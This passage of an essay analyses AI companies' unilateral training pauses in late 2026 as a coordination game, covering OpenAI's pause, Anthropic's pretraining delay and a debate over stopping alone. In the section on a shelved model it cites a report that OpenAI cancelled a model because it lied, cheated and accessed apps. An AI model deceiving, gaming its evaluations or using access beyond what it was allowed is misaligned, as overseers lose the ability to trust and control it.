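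No rival announced a matching pause in the following weeks. On 29 September, six companies including OpenAI signed the White House accord, which set no limit on speed. This is some evidence that endorsing a slowdown does not commit a company to joining one.

The rivals' continued training is weaker evidence that they rank T above R, because OpenAI did not ask them to stop and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Competitors could not know whether that meant a week or six months. A developer with stag hunt payoffs would have kept training if it expected OpenAI to restart soon.

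The companies also could not expect the government to hold everyone back. President Trump had just told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

### A shelved model and a delayed one

Three days after the September pause began, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The title of Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes the company's explanation. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October, according to Gangwar (2026), *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The company gave up a product it expected to be a major improvement, but it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models, Sol and Luna, a week before the cancellation.

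Rivals kept releasing models. The Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, according to The Next Web, and Bloomberg reported that Alibaba had launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November. In the US, Anthropic described its work with Claude Fable 5.2 that month, although it may have finished the model before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI itself released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

We can learn little from these dates, because developers spend months training and testing a model. Suppose four rivals each release a model every 13 weeks, at unrelated times. There is about a 92% chance that at least one of them releases a model during a six-week pause, even if all four start no new training runs during it. It would be more useful to know which runs the real rivals started in October and whether they had planned those runs before 28 September.

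*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports a different kind of restraint, which Amodei disclosed on 30 November. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls the delay very substantial in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He says that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted more time to improve security and alignment.

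This delay affects training, and rivals do not obviously share the reason for it. But they only heard about it after it had begun, and by 5 December they had had less than a week to respond. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished a round of pretraining and moved on to the next stage of its normal cycle. Another replied that an insider would expose a fake pause. A record of how Anthropic used its computing power before and after the decision would be better evidence than either guess.

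Outsiders could still study later how rivals responded to the delay. If a rival brought a large training run forward to December because Anthropic would not start until January, that would suggest the rival ranks T above R. If a rival postponed a run, we would need to know whether it did so because Anthropic had delayed or because of its own safety problems.

### The argument over stopping alone

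None of these companies stopped as a test of whether others would follow. In November 2026, several writers argued about whether a developer should stop without knowing if others would.

The essayist Scott Alexander began the argument with *Against SURA*, which attacks a strategy he called "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". By his definition, SURA's supporters think companies worried about alignment must stop even if they expect the race to continue, and that those companies' employees should quit. In the game, a company that followed this advice would accept S when it could have had P.

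Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, summarises Alexander's case against urging careful AI companies to stop alone. Alexander would most like a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but he thinks it probably won't happen. "Plan C" covers what people should do without one, and it depends on having careful companies at the frontier. Alexander argues that urging them to stop ruins this fallback and even makes a global pause less likely.

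Mowshowitz agrees that people should prepare for Plan C, but he doubts that moderate versions of SURA would harm it. Resignations can alert the public and politicians, and a company that keeps advancing uses up time that safety researchers need. These replies concern marginal changes, since one researcher quitting or one lab slowing down does not leave the frontier entirely to careless companies.

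Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C itself in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). As he describes it, careful companies race to widen their lead, pause together just before AI becomes extremely dangerous, and use the time to make one system safe. They then release it at the last moment before the others catch up. Buterin says this amounts to the same thing as openly nationalistic calls to win the race, because in both cases people speed up on the grounds that they are the good guys. Developers would all race if each of them reasoned this way.

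The plan also relies on R exceeding T when the careful companies are closest to superintelligence and have the most to gain by continuing alone, because that is when they would have to stop together. Alexander accepts that they might fail. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he says that a pause among such companies is his second choice, after a pause that includes governments. But he denies that the side he prefers should surrender if bargaining fails. He would not ask Ukraine to stop fighting, or ask a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

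Pace's comparisons include a militia that arms itself to overthrow Mexico's government before the drug cartels can, promising to restore democracy afterwards, and a safety company that starts to build a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than a competitor's. These newcomers add to the danger they say they want to prevent, whereas in Alexander's examples one side gives way and leaves its enemy stronger. Whether a careful AI company is more like Ukraine or the militia depends on how much its own work adds to the risk, and so does whether it should rank P above S.

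RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, illustrates the disagreement with numbers. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if your company builds it and a 60% chance if a rival does. If each is equally likely to win, a race has a 70% chance of turning out well, compared with 60% if you drop out. Suppose also that a joint pause would raise the chance to 90%. Stopping for good is then worthwhile only if you think there is more than a one-in-three chance that your rival will follow.

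The calculation changes if you can resume after pausing. Suppose a failed pause cuts your chance of winning from 50% to 40%. The chance of a good outcome after that failure is then 68%, and a pause is worth trying if the chance that your rival follows is above about 9%.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, makes this distinction in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026). He thinks Alexander attacks a weak version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a leading lab stops its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments, and moves the staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. The lab defines the pause to suit its own teams and offers to work with other companies and countries on a stronger definition. If others do not pause, it resumes training.

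In August, Irving had made the stronger claim that capabilities research at a frontier lab was no longer rational for anyone. He said "we are not in a Prisoners Dilemma", because one lab's decision to stop makes it easier for others to stop. On this view, S ranks above P as long as the danger is high enough. A conditional pause requires less agreement about the danger, since even a company that ranks P above S might try it if the chance of success were good.

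### Irving's pause as an experiment

A pause of this kind could also test a rival's preferences. But the threat to resume affects the result, because it limits how long the rival can benefit from advancing alone.

Suppose each developer receives the payoffs used at the start every month for a year. One developer pauses and will stay paused all year if its rival stops immediately. Otherwise, the first developer resumes after m months and both race for the rest of the year. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rival gets 3 × 12 = 36 by stopping and 4m + 2(12 − m) = 24 + 2m by racing, so it should race only if m is more than 6.

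| Rival's preferences | Payoff from stopping | Payoff from racing if the pause ends after 2 months | Payoff from racing if the pause ends after 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 36 | 28 | 42 |
| Stag hunt | 48 | 26 | 33 |
| Deadlock | 24 | 38 | 45 |

In a two-month trial, a rival in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt would stop, while a rival in a deadlock would race. A rival that stopped would show that it prefers both developers stopping (R) to both racing (P). To learn whether it also prefers both stopping to racing alone (T), the first developer would have to be willing to wait nine months, because only a rival in a stag hunt would stop in a trial that long.

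A developer that pauses alone gets a payoff of 1 a month instead of the 2 it would get in a race, so it loses 2 over a two-month test and 9 over a nine-month test. A real company could lose far more in nine months, because it could lose a lead of a few months and might never regain it. A company is therefore least likely to try the longer test, which would best distinguish a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma.

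A refusal to pause would be ambiguous even in the short version. The rival might have deadlock preferences, doubt that the pause was real, or expect a lasting advantage from racing alone for two months. If that advantage were worth 10, a rival in a prisoner's dilemma would get 38 by racing and 36 by stopping. Speeding up would be harder to explain as caution, because a stag hunter that believed in the pause would have no reason to accelerate. A partial slowdown would be weak evidence of the rival's payoffs, since any of these rivals might make a small concession to gain goodwill.

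Pausing might also hurt a developer in ways other than losing ground to rivals, such as the collapse in funding that wolajacy fears. OpenAI paused twice in three months and still released a new model in November, so a short pause doesn't necessarily have that effect. But OpenAI said it paused to fix particular problems, and investors might react differently to a company that stopped without knowing what its rivals would do.

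A rival that wanted the first developer to stay paused could pretend to have stopped. It could announce a pause during a natural gap between training runs, move computing power to projects with other names, or call capabilities research "product work". It could hide a stronger internal AI model, as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can. It could also agree in principle to pause and then spend months discussing what counts as a pause.

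The first developer could also wrongly conclude that its rival was racing, because a rival that had stopped training might still release models it had already finished. Irving warns that companies rarely act on ambiguous evidence about what other players will do, so he thinks a conditional pause may be no easier to arrange than a simple one. A company that was losing money by waiting would also be tempted to decide too soon that its experiment had failed. It could guard against this by setting the terms in advance and letting an outside group judge the result.

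Some rivals may never let such a group in. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) proposes a similar sequence between countries. The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to show China that it was serious, then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then only as fast as it needed to stay ahead. The pause serves partly to start a negotiation. If China kept training during the first weeks of talks, that could mean it wanted to race, or that it was waiting to see the terms.
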